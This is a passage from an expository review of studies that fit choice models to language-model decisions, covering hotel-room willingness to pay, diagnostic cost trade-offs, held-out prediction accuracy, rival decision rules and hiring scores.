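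The fitted willingness to pay is lower for all three models than for the guests when it comes to the view, and higher for the club and free cancellation. Adjusting for inflation widens the gap for the view, because it raises the human figure from HK$771 to HK$909 in 2025 prices. Changing habits may explain some of the other gaps, as a guest smartphone was more useful in 2015. The club also has the longest description in the prompt, which increases its influence on the choice. Reusens and colleagues use the human values for orientation, not as correct answers. This is right because the prompt doesn't describe the user, and a business traveller and a backpacker would want different rooms.

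The estimates are steadier for some models than for others. Reusens and colleagues drew a new set of 240 pairs, quoted prices in US dollars, and ran each choice ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The values for Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little with the new pairs or the higher temperature, while Llama's varied most. Changing the currency mostly had little effect, although it made GPT-4o's value for club access more extreme. Swapping the order of the rooms could have a larger effect. GPT-4o's value for the harbour view was HK$116 in the original order and HK$365 in the swapped one.

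### When the ratio breaks down

A willingness-to-pay estimate is informative only if price has a clear negative weight and the choices involve real trade-offs. Reusens and colleagues found that adding information about the user can make these conditions fail in several ways.

In one prompt, the user is on a business trip, and the company pays for everything and wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. With this prompt, in the first version of the study, the estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$14,162 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with HK$513 for human business travellers. Price hardly matters to someone with a generous employer, so its weight is close to zero, and dividing by it makes every other attribute look enormously valuable. The prices of two rooms never differed by more than HK$1,600, so the experiment can't show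 whether a model would pay HK$14,000 for club access. We can conclude only that club access was worth more than the price differences on offer.

The opposite prompt describes a student who wants to travel the world as cheaply as possible. With this prompt, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95 per cent of the pairs, and several values became negative, which taken literally means the student would pay to avoid those features. Llama's values were −HK$190 for club access and −HK$22 for the harbour view, and GPT-4o's value for the view was −HK$20. Neither model's value for the view was significantly different from zero, so these values are not evidence of a dislike. Llama's value for club access was significant, but when nearly all choices follow the price, the other weights depend on a few exceptions, and any peculiarity in those pairs can change the sign.

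Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room for the student. This is perfect separation, the case mentioned earlier in which larger weights always fit better and the search never converges. Suppose a HK$400 difference between two rooms adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the cheaper one. The choice model then gives the observed choice a probability of 88 per cent. Doubling the price weight raises this to 98 per cent, and doubling it again to 99.97 per cent. In terms of the scale problem, the best weight would be infinitely large compared with the noise.

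Gemini chose the cheaper room even when it saved only HK$400, so under a weighted sum, the extra comforts of the more expensive rooms in those pairs were together worth less than HK$400 to it. Reusens and colleagues observe that human travellers rarely decide on price alone, and that a slightly more expensive refundable room may save money in the end. Offering rooms that differ by HK$20 instead of HK$400 could show whether Gemini would ever choose the more expensive room for that reason. Pairs with equal prices would also help, because price can't decide the choice. About one pair in five has equal prices if the pairing is purely random.

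The last kind of breakdown came from combining the business traveller with three past choices in which the user had always taken the more expensive room. Gemini's price weight then became positive, which made the willingness to pay negative for every desirable attribute. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method has failed. They are right about the conversion into money, since a price increase can't offset a benefit if higher prices make the model more likely to choose a room. But I would not call the choices incoherent, because continuing the user's pattern is a reasonable response to the examples. Gemini may also have treated a higher price as a sign of more comfort, in which case the price weight reflects expected comfort rather than a preference for spending more.

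### Preferences or beliefs?

The same ambiguity affects any choice whose consequences are uncertain. A doctor who orders a brain scan for every patient with a headache may think that tumours are common among these patients, or may think that they are very rare but dread missing one. The choices alone are consistent with both explanations, and so would be a large fitted weight on "headache".

A little algebra shows how the two trade off. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, c(FP) the cost of a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient as ill) and c(FN) the cost of a false negative (missing an illness). The expected costs are

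- diagnose illness: (1 − p) × c(FP)
- diagnose no illness: p × c(FN)

Someone who minimises expected loss diagnoses illness when p × c(FN) is greater than (1 − p) × c(FP). If the two errors are equally bad, this requires a probability above 50 per cent. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

To separate beliefs from costs, Yamin and colleagues give the language model a description of a patient and ask how likely it is that the patient has the condition. In a fresh context, they give it the same description and ask for a diagnosis. The first line of the reply is for whether the model can make a decision, and the second is for what it would decide if it had to. They treat a "No" on the first line as deferring to further testing, which has its own cost, c(defer), whether or not the patient is ill.

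The choice model is a logit with three options, but each option's systematic score is now its negative expected cost, calculated from the probability the language model reported. Yamin and colleagues fit the three costs by maximum likelihood. Because of the scale problem, only the ratios of the costs are meaningful, so they report the costs of a false negative and of deferral relative to that of a false positive. For example, if a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and deferral 0.3, it is best to diagnose no illness when the probability of illness is below 7.5 per cent, diagnose illness when it is above 70 per cent, and defer in between.

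They applied this to GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. The four diagnostic tasks were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The heart disease cases come from a hospital's heart recordings, and the diabetes cases from a large American health survey. For the other two tasks, clinicians specified the probabilities that link symptoms to the condition.

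The meaning of the fitted weights depends on whether the language model acts on the probability it reports. Yamin and colleagues added random noise to the reports, shifting them by about 10 per cent on average, and the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5 per cent. Averaging five reports per patient changed the ratios by less than 2 per cent. These tests rule out random inconsistency as a serious problem, but not systematic error. If a model always reported a lower probability of illness than the one it acted on, the fitted weights would overstate its aversion to missed diagnoses, and neither test would detect this.

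Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probability in a prompt that specified the costs of errors. The reported probabilities shifted most for Llama and DeepSeek. Llama's fitted cost ratio of false negatives to false positives changed by a median of 0.59, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5 at minimal effort. For Llama at least, belief and cost are harder to separate than the method assumes.

### How consistent are the diagnoses?

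The fitted costs and the relevant probability determine the best decision for each patient. Yamin and colleagues' consistency score is the percentage of patients for whom the language model made that decision. They calculated it for the basic prompt, for prompts that also gave the model its own earlier probability estimate or the true probability, and for prompts that specified the cost of each error. They also calculated it using costs that the model itself had stated.

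| Costs and prompt | GPT-5 minimal | GPT-5 high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported costs, in general | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Self-reported costs, for the patient | 28.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| Fitted costs, basic prompt | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Fitted costs, own probability shown | 86.9% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Fitted costs, true probability shown | 89.8% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
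| Fitted costs, target costs shown | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% |

The scores for the basic prompt look respectable but are hard to interpret, because some models almost always deferred. Suppose a language model defers for 95 patients out of 100. A fitted deferral cost close to zero then predicts deferral for everybody and scores 95 per cent, without showing how the model weighs errors. That leaves only five patients from which to estimate the ratio of false negatives to false positives. It would be fairer to compare each consistency score with the share of the most common decision, and to count only the excess as evidence of trade-offs.

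GPT-5 at minimal effort may be an example. On diabetes, its score with the basic prompt was 98.6 per cent, the highest of any model on any task with that prompt. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the score fell to 72.0 per cent. We would expect such a fall if the model had been deferring nearly every time and then began to make diagnoses. Its forced answers, on the second line of the reply, would be more informative because they show which diagnosis it would choose even when it defers.

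Yamin and colleagues conclude that a stated probability makes the models more decisive and raises the fitted cost of deferral. However, their prompts also differ in the example of the required format that ends each one. The example begins "Can decide: No" in the basic prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts with a probability or target costs. Language models often copy details of an example, so some of the deferral may come from the example rather than from caution. Running the basic prompt with each example would be an easy way to test this.

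GPT-5 at high effort could have achieved its perfect score without weighing costs. With three possible decisions, minimising expected cost always amounts to applying two cut-offs to the probability of illness: no illness below the first, illness above the second, and deferral between them. The two fitted ratios can produce any pair of cut-offs, so a model can score 100 per cent by reading a probability in the prompt and applying fixed cut-offs to it. This is still a real regularity, and useful to anyone who relies on the model's diagnoses, but it is simpler than forming a probability from symptoms and weighing it against the consequences.

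In most cases, self-reported costs predicted the models' decisions much less well than fitted costs did. All four models reported a higher cost for missing an illness, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. For GPT-5 at minimal effort, the self-reported costs for diabetes predicted none of its decisions. This could happen if the model kept deferring when deferral was never the best choice under those costs.

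The comparison favours the fitted costs in two ways. Unlike the self-reported costs, they were estimated from the same decisions used to test them. The models were also asked what the relative costs "should be", in one case for the design of a clinical support system. A model could answer that question sensibly and still decide by other standards, just as a doctor can describe good practice without following it. The low scores therefore show that a model's stated costs are not a reliable guide to its diagnoses, but they may not show that it is unable to describe itself.

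### Predicting the effect of an instruction

If fitted costs describe something stable, they should help predict what happens when a user tells the language model to apply different ones. Yamin and colleagues put several sets of target costs into the prompt and fitted the costs again. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the target, but often stopped short or overshot it. They moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 at high effort and 25 per cent at minimal effort, and did so most often for DeepSeek R1.

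They then tried to predict how much each instruction would help. They simulated a decision-maker with the language model's reported probabilities and its originally fitted costs, and added up the cost of its mistakes using the target costs. Then they replaced the decision-maker's fitted costs with the target costs, kept the probabilities the same, and calculated the percentage by which the total fell. This percentage is the target prediction, and it can be calculated without knowing how the language model responds to the instruction. Across models, tasks and target costs, its correlation with the actual reduction was 0.56. The fitted costs therefore contain some information about which models stand to gain from being told what errors cost, but they account for only about a third of the variation in the size of the gain.

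For a second prediction, Yamin and colleagues replaced the target costs with costs refitted to the decisions the model made after the instruction. The correlation rose to 0.91. They take this as evidence that the prediction from target costs falls short mainly because the models adopt the requested costs imperfectly, and that separating beliefs from costs still describes the decisions well.

The second figure is partly circular, because the refitted costs come from the same decisions whose consequences they are used to predict. This makes a high correlation much easier to achieve. It isn't guaranteed, because two ratios have to summarise the decisions for all the patients in a task, and they would do so poorly if a language model responded to the instruction erratically. But nobody could have made this prediction before seeing the steered decisions. Refitting the costs on half of the patients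 and predicting the outcome for the other half would remove most of the circularity. The change in the example answer may also have contributed to the gap between the two correlations. If seeing "Can decide: Yes" makes a model defer less often, the target prediction can't account for that effect, whereas the refitted costs include it as a higher cost of deferral.

Yamin and colleagues also gave the models the true probability of illness. If this only corrected the models' beliefs, one could predict the benefit by inserting the true probabilities into the choice model and keeping the original costs. Surprisingly, that prediction had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, but the earlier objection applies here too. Yamin and colleagues infer that a stated probability changes the costs the model appears to apply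 as well as its beliefs. The negative correlation doesn't depend on refitting, and it shows that costs fitted under one prompt can fail under another that adds a number. It doesn't show whether the number or the altered example was responsible.

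## How well do fitted models predict choices they have not seen?

The refitted costs in the diagnosis study predicted decisions well partly because Yamin and colleagues had estimated them from those same decisions. Any choice model has this advantage on its own training data, because fitting adjusts its weights to chance variation in the answers as well as to real patterns. To remove this advantage, researchers fit the choice model on some of the problems and compare its predictions with the language model's answers to the rest.

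A logit model with an intercept and four weights, fitted to 4,800 answers, predicts those answers only slightly better than new ones, because five parameters can't encode much of the detail in those answers. The gap is much larger for a flexible model, such as a table with a separate entry for every pattern of attribute differences. Without held-out problems, the more flexible model would nearly always appear better.

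The split between training and test sets has to keep all versions of a problem together. Freedman and Toni write each of their 500 problems per theme in four versions, for a total of 2,000 prompts per theme. If they had randomly assigned 80 per cent of these prompts to the training set, more than 99 per cent of the test prompts would have had another version of the same problem in the training set. A program could then score well by recording which drug had been chosen before, without any information about efficacy or safety. They split by problem instead, so a problem's four versions and their twelve answers are always in the same set.

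*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies the same rule to games with several rounds, keeping all rounds and repetitions of a scenario together. It also uses a battery of standard questions about money and the environment, in which differently worded questions can offer the same payoffs. For one test, it therefore removes any training question whose payoffs match those of a test question.

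### Three ways to score a prediction

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of the language model's answers that match the choice model's predictions. The choice model predicts whichever option it gives a probability above 50 per cent, so a probability of 51 per cent for drug A counts the same as one of 99 per cent.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the confidence of each prediction into account. It is the average, over all answers, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the choice model gave to the answer. Lower is better. A choice model that always gives each of two options a probability of 50 per cent scores ln 2, or 0.693. If it gives drug A a probability of 62 per cent, it scores 0.48 when the language model picks A and 0.97 when it picks B. An answer with a predicted probability of 1 per cent scores 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh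 many good predictions.

McFadden's pseudo-R² compares the NLL with that of a baseline:

pseudo-R² = 1 − NLL(choice model) / NLL(baseline)

The baseline has an intercept but no attributes, so it predicts the same probability of A for every prompt. A value of 0 means that the attributes don't improve the predictions, and a value of 1 would require predicting every answer with certainty. The value can be negative on held-out problems. This score is more informative than the agreement rate when a language model always picks the first drug. The agreement rate would be 100 per cent, even though the attributes would not improve on the baseline, which would already be perfect.

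The pseudo-R² isn't a share of explained variance, and a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the choice model is bad. Suppose a language model picks drug A in 80 of 100 runs of a prompt. One choice model gives A a probability of 51 per cent and another gives it 80 per cent. Both have an agreement rate of 80 per cent, but their NLLs are 0.68 and 0.50. Their pseudo-R² values, measured against a coin flip, are 0.02 and 0.28. The second model has the probability exactly right, and no predictor could do better on that prompt without knowing how each run would turn out. We can't tell from any one of the three scores alone whether the choice model is wrong or the language model is erratic.

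### Results on the drug, policy and software choices

Across the three main themes and eight settings, Freedman and Toni's fitted model agreed with 80.4 per cent of the held-out answers (95 per cent confidence interval 79.4 to 81.2). The table shows the model's agreement rates, in per cent, and those of two simple rules that need no fitting.

| Predictor and setting | Drugs | Policy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
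| Fitted: GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 87.8 | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| Fitted: GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 81.6 | 89.0 | 85.9 |
| Fitted: GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 80.0 | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| Fitted: GPT-5-nano, low reasoning | 79.7 | 85.8 | 75.2 |
| Fitted: Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 75.6 | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Fitted: Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 77.5 | 86.8 | 80.3 |
| Fitted: Ministral-3-14B, instruct version | 75.9 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
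| Fitted: Ministral-3-14B, reasoning version | 65.2 | 66.2 | 64.6 |
| Fitted: all settings | 77.9 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
| Equal weights: all settings | 70.3 | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| Count of better attributes: all settings | 62.4 | 63.8 | 63.9 |

The reasoning version of Ministral is the hardest to predict in every theme, at about 65 per cent. Without that model, the average would be 82.5 per cent. More reasoning also made choices less predictable in eight of the twelve comparisons. The reasoning may add randomness, or it may lead to choices that a weighted sum can't describe. A limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may have cut off some of Ministral's reasoning, but Qwen3-14B had the same limit and was much easier to predict.

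The equal-weight rule adds up each option's attribute levels and predicts the option with the higher total. The count-better rule predicts the option that is better on more attributes, regardless of how much better it is. Overall, the equal-weight rule is right 69.2 per cent of the time and the count-better rule 63.4 per cent. The model with fitted weights is 11 percentage points more accurate than the equal-weight rule.

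Part of this gain comes from ties, because both rules predict option A when the totals or counts are equal. If every pair with a trade-off is equally likely, the totals are equal in about 25 per cent of pairs. Each pair appears with the labels in both orders, so predicting A is right for roughly half of these ties, and the equal-weight rule must be right for about 76 per cent of the other answers. If the fitted model predicts tied pairs as well as it predicts the rest, ties account for nearly 8 points of the 11-point gain. Breaking ties is a legitimate use of fitted weights, but the weights add only a few points where the simple total favours one option.

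For the same three themes, the NLL was 1.207 per prompt, with three answers to each prompt. If this NLL leaves out the binomial coefficient, as the fitting formula given earlier does, a coin flip would give an NLL of 3 × ln 2 = 2.08, and the pseudo-R² against that baseline is 0.42. The pseudo-R² is lower if the reported NLL includes the coefficient.

The NLL also depends on how difficult the problems are. It was 1.30 for the drug theme, but fell to 1.08 when packaging symmetry replaced durability and to 1.06 when label border thickness did. It fell because replacing durability turned many trade-offs into easy choices, rather than because the language models became much more systematic. In about 28 per cent of the possible pairs, one drug's only advantage is on the irrelevant attribute.

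In the hospital task, which has six attributes, the agreement rate was 84.7 per cent for GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning and 89.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B with thinking off. In the main themes, the rates at the same settings were 85.9 to 88.7 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 75.6 to 88.7 per cent for Qwen3-14B, so GPT-5-mini was slightly harder to predict in the hospital task and Qwen3-14B was easier. Freedman and Toni give no simple-rule scores for this task, so we can't tell how much of the agreement depends on the fitted weights.

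### How much of the error is randomness?

A language model that gives different answers to the same problem can't be predicted perfectly. Freedman and Toni found that two of the twelve answers to a problem favoured the same option 73.3 per cent of the time on average. This inconsistency limits how often any predictor that uses only the problem can agree with the model.

Suppose the language model favours one drug with probability q, the same for every problem. Two independent answers agree if both favour that drug or both favour the other, so

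q² + (1 − q)² = 0.733

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.733 − 1)) / 2 = 0.84

The best possible predictor always names the favoured drug and is right 84 per cent of the time.

If q varies between problems, the ceiling can only be lower. For example, the language model might always give the same answer to 47 per cent of the problems and choose at random between the two options on the rest. Two answers would again agree 73.3 per cent of the time, and the best predictor would also be right 73.3 per cent of the time, because it would get all of the first group and half of the second. The ceiling is therefore between 73 and 84 per cent, depending on how the randomness is distributed across problems.

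The fitted model's 80.4 per cent agreement rate and this ceiling may not cover the same cases, so comparing them does not establish that the model is nearly perfect. The agreement rate averages the three main themes and all eight settings, while Freedman and Toni describe the 73.3 per cent only as a pooled mean over conditions. If that mean includes the control themes, the easier choices there have probably raised it. It is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 68.5 to 77.7 per cent, which corresponds to an upper limit on the ceiling of 80 to 87 per cent.

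Another complication is that 84 per cent isn't a strict limit for predictors that use the labels or the attribute order as well as the problem itself. Twelve answers make 66 pairs, and 54 of these compare answers to different versions of the prompt, so some of the disagreement comes from swapped labels or reordered attributes rather than from sampling. The fitted model has an intercept, so it can change its prediction when the labels are swapped. A predictor that also used the attribute order might do better still.

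The hospital task allows a fairer comparison, because both figures come from the same answers. Two answers to the same problem agreed 82.2 per cent of the time for GPT-5-mini and 86.1 per cent for Qwen3-14B, so a predictor that sees only the problem could be right at most 90 and 92 per cent of the time. The fitted model was right 84.7 and 89.0 per cent of the time. Randomness therefore accounts for most of its errors in this task, and a better formula could gain only about five points for GPT-5-mini and four for Qwen3-14B, unless it also used the prompt's layout.

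Predicting the most common of the twelve answers to each problem also reduces the effect of randomness. In the pooled results, the fitted model predicted this answer correctly for 87.0 per cent of problems. Some of the errors are probably on problems where the answers were almost evenly split, so the majority was partly luck. On other problems, the choices may follow a rule that the weighted sum misses.

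The ceiling also depends on how much of the language model's output the predictor can use. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Someone who could read the reasoning could therefore predict much of the variation that looks like noise to someone who knows only the case.

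When a language model answers immediately with a single token, q can be calculated from the token scores. Averaging the larger of q and 1 − q over the prompts would then give the exact ceiling. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read token scores directly from open-weight models.

### From new problems to new tasks

Freedman and Toni's test problems are new, but they come from the same generator as the training problems and use the same attributes, levels, wording and objective. The agreement rate of 80.4 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well the weights would predict choices with a fifth attribute or a different goal. Freedman and Toni don't report how well the weights from one theme predict choices in another. The control themes would make an easy first test, since they keep efficacy, adherence and safety. The drug weights for these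 three attributes, with a weight of zero for packaging symmetry, ought to predict the control choices well.

Even adding an option can make a fitted model's predictions less accurate. Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between financial assets described by their expected return and standard deviation, then added a third asset that was plainly worse than one of the original two. Under the logit formula, this should not affect the odds between the original two, but it could change how strongly a language model preferred one to the other. The order of preference was more stable. A choice model fitted to pairs would therefore often still predict the most likely choice from a larger menu but get the probabilities wrong. The NLL would show this error, but the agreement rate might not.

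Smolin and Wilder tested transfer to new wordings and new subjects. Their cases involve screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the language model 16 questions, including a request for a probability and 13 decisions. They used some of the answers to infer a single number, z, which represents the language model's degree of belief, for example that the patient is ill. They then predicted the other answers from z.

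Some of the decisions come with explicit stakes, in one of three forms: a probability threshold, the relative costs of two errors, or a bet. Each implies a threshold τ. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above one third. To predict decisions in a form that was absent from the training data, they used

logit P(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

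with the same α and β for every form. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate when they fitted the formula on two forms and tested it on the third, when they did the same with subjects, and when they changed both at once. It explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in these decisions. Transfer was much weaker for less capable models.

This is good evidence that a strong language model's answers about a case are consistent with each other. It is weaker evidence about attribute weights, because the predictor needs the language model's other answers to the same case, whereas a choice model like the one fitted to the drug task has to predict the decision from the description alone. The prompt also supplies τ, so the transfer succeeds partly because capable models follow instructions about thresholds.

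Abels and colleagues come closer to transferring the weights themselves. They use three games in which the language model and a scripted partner either contribute to a shared fund, pay to prevent a collective loss, or draw on a common resource. The choice model has weights for the language model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, plus parameters for imperfect decisions, such as short-sighted planning and random lapses. They fitted the choice model in one game and used it unchanged to predict choices in another. It usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a benchmark that assumes the language model follows the priorities in its instructions perfectly.

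That success should be discounted somewhat. The language models had been told what to value, in 23 different combinations, and both games used the same instructions, so weights that carry over may reflect the instructions more than any lasting priorities of the language model. The benchmark is also easy to beat on NLL, as Abels and colleagues point out, because it gives almost no probability to any action except the one it ranks best. Comparing the transferred weights with weights fitted in the new game would show how much accuracy the transfer loses.

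When the language models were not told what to value, the weights fitted to their simple choices did not carry over to the games. In the standard questions, all three models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, the fitted weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. For every model and every game, the weights from the questions predicted a lower payoff for the language model than it earned, even in the final round, where planning ahead can't matter. Perhaps the models took a prompt with rounds and tokens to mean that the aim was to win, but a user who relied on the simple questions would still have expected a more generous agent.

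Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility to each outcome. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. This isn't comparable with the 80.4 per cent for the drug, policy and software choices, because the outcomes may have been further apart in utility, which would make the choices easier to predict. The fit had also already estimated the utilities of the outcomes in the held-out pairs, whereas most of the drug profiles in a test pair have to be scored from their attributes.

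The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, after being promised either an outcome they valued highly or one they valued little if the text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the more valued one only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since the judges preferred texts written after a direct appeal for effort 76.8 per cent of the time. Utilities that predict a model's choices almost perfectly can therefore fail to predict how much effort it makes.

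The two kinds of evidence also come from different generations of language models. Freedman and Toni's results for weighted attributes cover four fairly small models from 2025. The transfer studies include newer models. Zhou and Ackerman's study includes GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the study by Abels and colleagues includes Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The nine models in Smolin and Wilder's study range from Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.6 Terra from 2026, and the more capable ones were generally easier to predict. If the same is true of choices between profiles, 80.4 per cent may be too low for current models. The drug task partly supports this, since GPT-5-mini was easier to predict than GPT-5-nano in five of the six comparisons at the same reasoning setting.

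## Do the choices follow a weighted sum of attributes or some other rule?

A choice model can predict four out of five answers and still have the wrong formula. There are several ways to choose between two drugs when neither is best on everything, and a weighted sum is only one of them:

- The weighted sum uses the invented weights from earlier: 1.2 for efficacy, 0.6 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence.
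- Equal weights means adding up the levels and picking the higher total.
- Most attributes won means picking the drug that is better on more attributes, however small each lead.
- Efficacy first means picking the more effective drug and using safety, then durability, then adherence only to break ties. Economists call such a rule lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter.
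- A safety threshold means rejecting a drug with low safety if the other is safer, and otherwise using the weighted sum.

The table gives the levels in the order efficacy, adherence, safety, durability, followed by the drug that each rule picks.

| Pair | Drug A | Drug B | Weighted sum | Equal weights | Most attributes | Efficacy first | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, low, medium, low | low, medium, high, medium | A | B | B | A | A |
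| 2 | high, low, low, low | low, medium, medium, medium | A | B | B | A | B |
| 3 | high, low, medium, low | medium, medium, high, medium | B | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | medium, medium, medium, high | medium, medium, high, low | A | A | tie | B | A |

Each rule makes a different set of four predictions. In pairs 1 and 3, drug A is one level worse than drug B on every attribute except efficacy, where its lead shrinks from two levels to one. The weighted sum's prediction then changes from A to B, but the efficacy-first rule still predicts A. Pairs 1 and 2 have the same differences between the drugs, but drug A's safety is medium in pair 1 and low in pair 2, so only the threshold rule's prediction changes.

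The equal-weights rule and the most-attributes-won rule are harder to tell apart. With four attributes and three levels, they never favor opposite options, because a lead on one attribute is at most two levels and can at most cancel one-level leads on two others. They differ only when one rule produces a tie and the other doesn't, as in pair 4. An experiment with more levels would separate them better.

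A rule can also include interactions, where the weight of one attribute depends on the level of another. For example, efficacy might count for less when adherence is low, since a drug can't help patients who don't take it. To detect an interaction, a researcher has to vary both attributes and check whether their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

### Why a weighted sum predicts well even when it is wrong

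Some of these rules can be written as weighted sums. With three levels per attribute, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduce efficacy first exactly, because one level of efficacy (27) outweighs two-level deficits on all the other attributes combined (26). Fitting a weighted sum therefore can't rule out a lexicographic chooser, which would show up as very unequal weights.

A weighted sum can come close to the safety threshold but can't reproduce it exactly. If the weight on safety is so large that the safer drug always wins, and the other weights stay the same, the sum agrees with the threshold rule in about 87 per cent of the 2,025 possible pairs. The two disagree only when one drug has medium safety, the other has high safety, and the remaining attributes favour the first strongly enough for the threshold rule to choose it. A language model that applied the threshold with a little randomness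 could easily produce the 80.4 per cent agreement that Freedman and Toni found for their fitted model.

All these rules favor higher attribute levels over lower ones. They differ only in how they resolve conflicts between attributes, and many conflicts are lopsided enough that every sensible rule gives the same answer. Good predictions on randomly drawn pairs are therefore weak evidence about which rule the model follows, and pairs on which the rules predict different choices are much more informative.

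### Comparing three formulas on the same answers

Freedman and Toni tested the weighted sum against two models that are more flexible. One estimates separate effects for a one-level and a two-level lead on each attribute, so a two-level lead doesn't have to count twice as much. This model includes the rule of choosing the option that wins on the most attributes as a special case, in which both leads have the same effect.

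The other is a lookup table with an entry for each pattern of differences across the four attributes. It can represent any interaction between the differences, but many patterns have few answers. Each entry therefore combines the observed answers with the prediction p₀ of the separate-effects model:

p = (k + λ × p₀) / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of answers with that pattern, k is the number that chose A, and λ sets how much weight the other model gets. For example, with k = 9, n = 12, p₀ = 0.6 and λ = 10, the entry is 15/22, or about 0.68. Freedman and Toni chose λ by cross-validation, testing different values on problems left out of the fit.

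| Fitted model | Agreement with held-out answers | Negative log-likelihood per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 80.4% | 1.207 |
| Separate one-level and two-level effects | 80.5% | 1.195 |
| Lookup table | 80.6% | 1.204 |

The models also mostly give the same fitted driver, which is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. Across the three main themes, the weighted sum and the separate-effects model give the same driver in 96 per cent of cases, and the weighted sum and the lookup table do so in 93 per cent. Agreement is lowest for the drug theme, where the weighted sum and the lookup table match in 89 per cent of cases.

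These results show that the weighted sum summarizes the choices well, but they are weaker evidence about the underlying rule. The lookup table had 400 problems to cover 232 patterns, fewer than two per pattern on average. With so little data, its estimates depend heavily on the separate-effects model, and it could easily miss an interaction that affects only a few patterns. The answers were also random enough that no formula could have predicted them much better than the weighted sum did.

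All three models also use only the differences between the drugs, so they must make the same prediction for pairs 1 and 2 in the example above, even though the safety threshold separates the two pairs. We therefore can't tell from the models' similar scores whether a language model treats low safety as unacceptable. Freedman and Toni have published their data, so anyone could check this by giving the step from low to medium safety a different weight from the step from medium to high.

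The control themes provide clearer evidence against equal weighting and against choosing the option that wins on the most attributes. Under either rule, an irrelevant attribute such as packaging symmetry or label border thickness would have as much influence as efficacy and would be the fitted driver about a quarter of the time. It was the fitted driver in only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of cases, and was named as the most important attribute in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the language models' answers.

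The low driver rate alone doesn't prove that packaging, the irrelevant attribute, has no influence, because an attribute with a small weight rarely makes the largest contribution. But packaging is one drug's only advantage in about 28 per cent of possible pairs, and it must be the driver whenever the choice model predicts that drug. The low driver rate therefore means that the model predicted that drug in at most about 6 per cent of these pairs, so packaging almost never outweighed even a small medical advantage.

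### Scores for job candidates

In January 2026, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues published a test with more attributes and far more data, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They generated 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers by combining every level of every attribute. The attributes included skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the freelance platform, education, and a first name that signalled gender and ethnicity. They matched each profile with 16 project descriptions, making 172,800 combinations. Gemini 2.0 Flash, announced in December 2024, rated each candidate's chance of being hired from 0 to 10 and briefly justified the score.

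Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the scores, with a separate coefficient for each level. They measured these coefficients against a reference candidate who matched the project in every respect.

| Change from the reference candidate | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
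| Wants remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Similar but not identical skills | −0.3 |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's instead of master's degree | −0.06 |

The weighted sum accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.90). A random forest, a much more flexible model that can represent interactions, reached an R² of only 0.93 on the data used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the language model behaves as if it applied a weighted sum.

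The high R² depends heavily on one attribute, though. A third of the profiles have too little experience and lose 2.25 points, which alone produces a variance of 2.25² × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1.13, out of a total of 1.3² = 1.69. A rule that checked only whether the candidate had enough experience would therefore have an R² of about 0.67. If all the candidates had enough experience, the same kind of model might fit less well.

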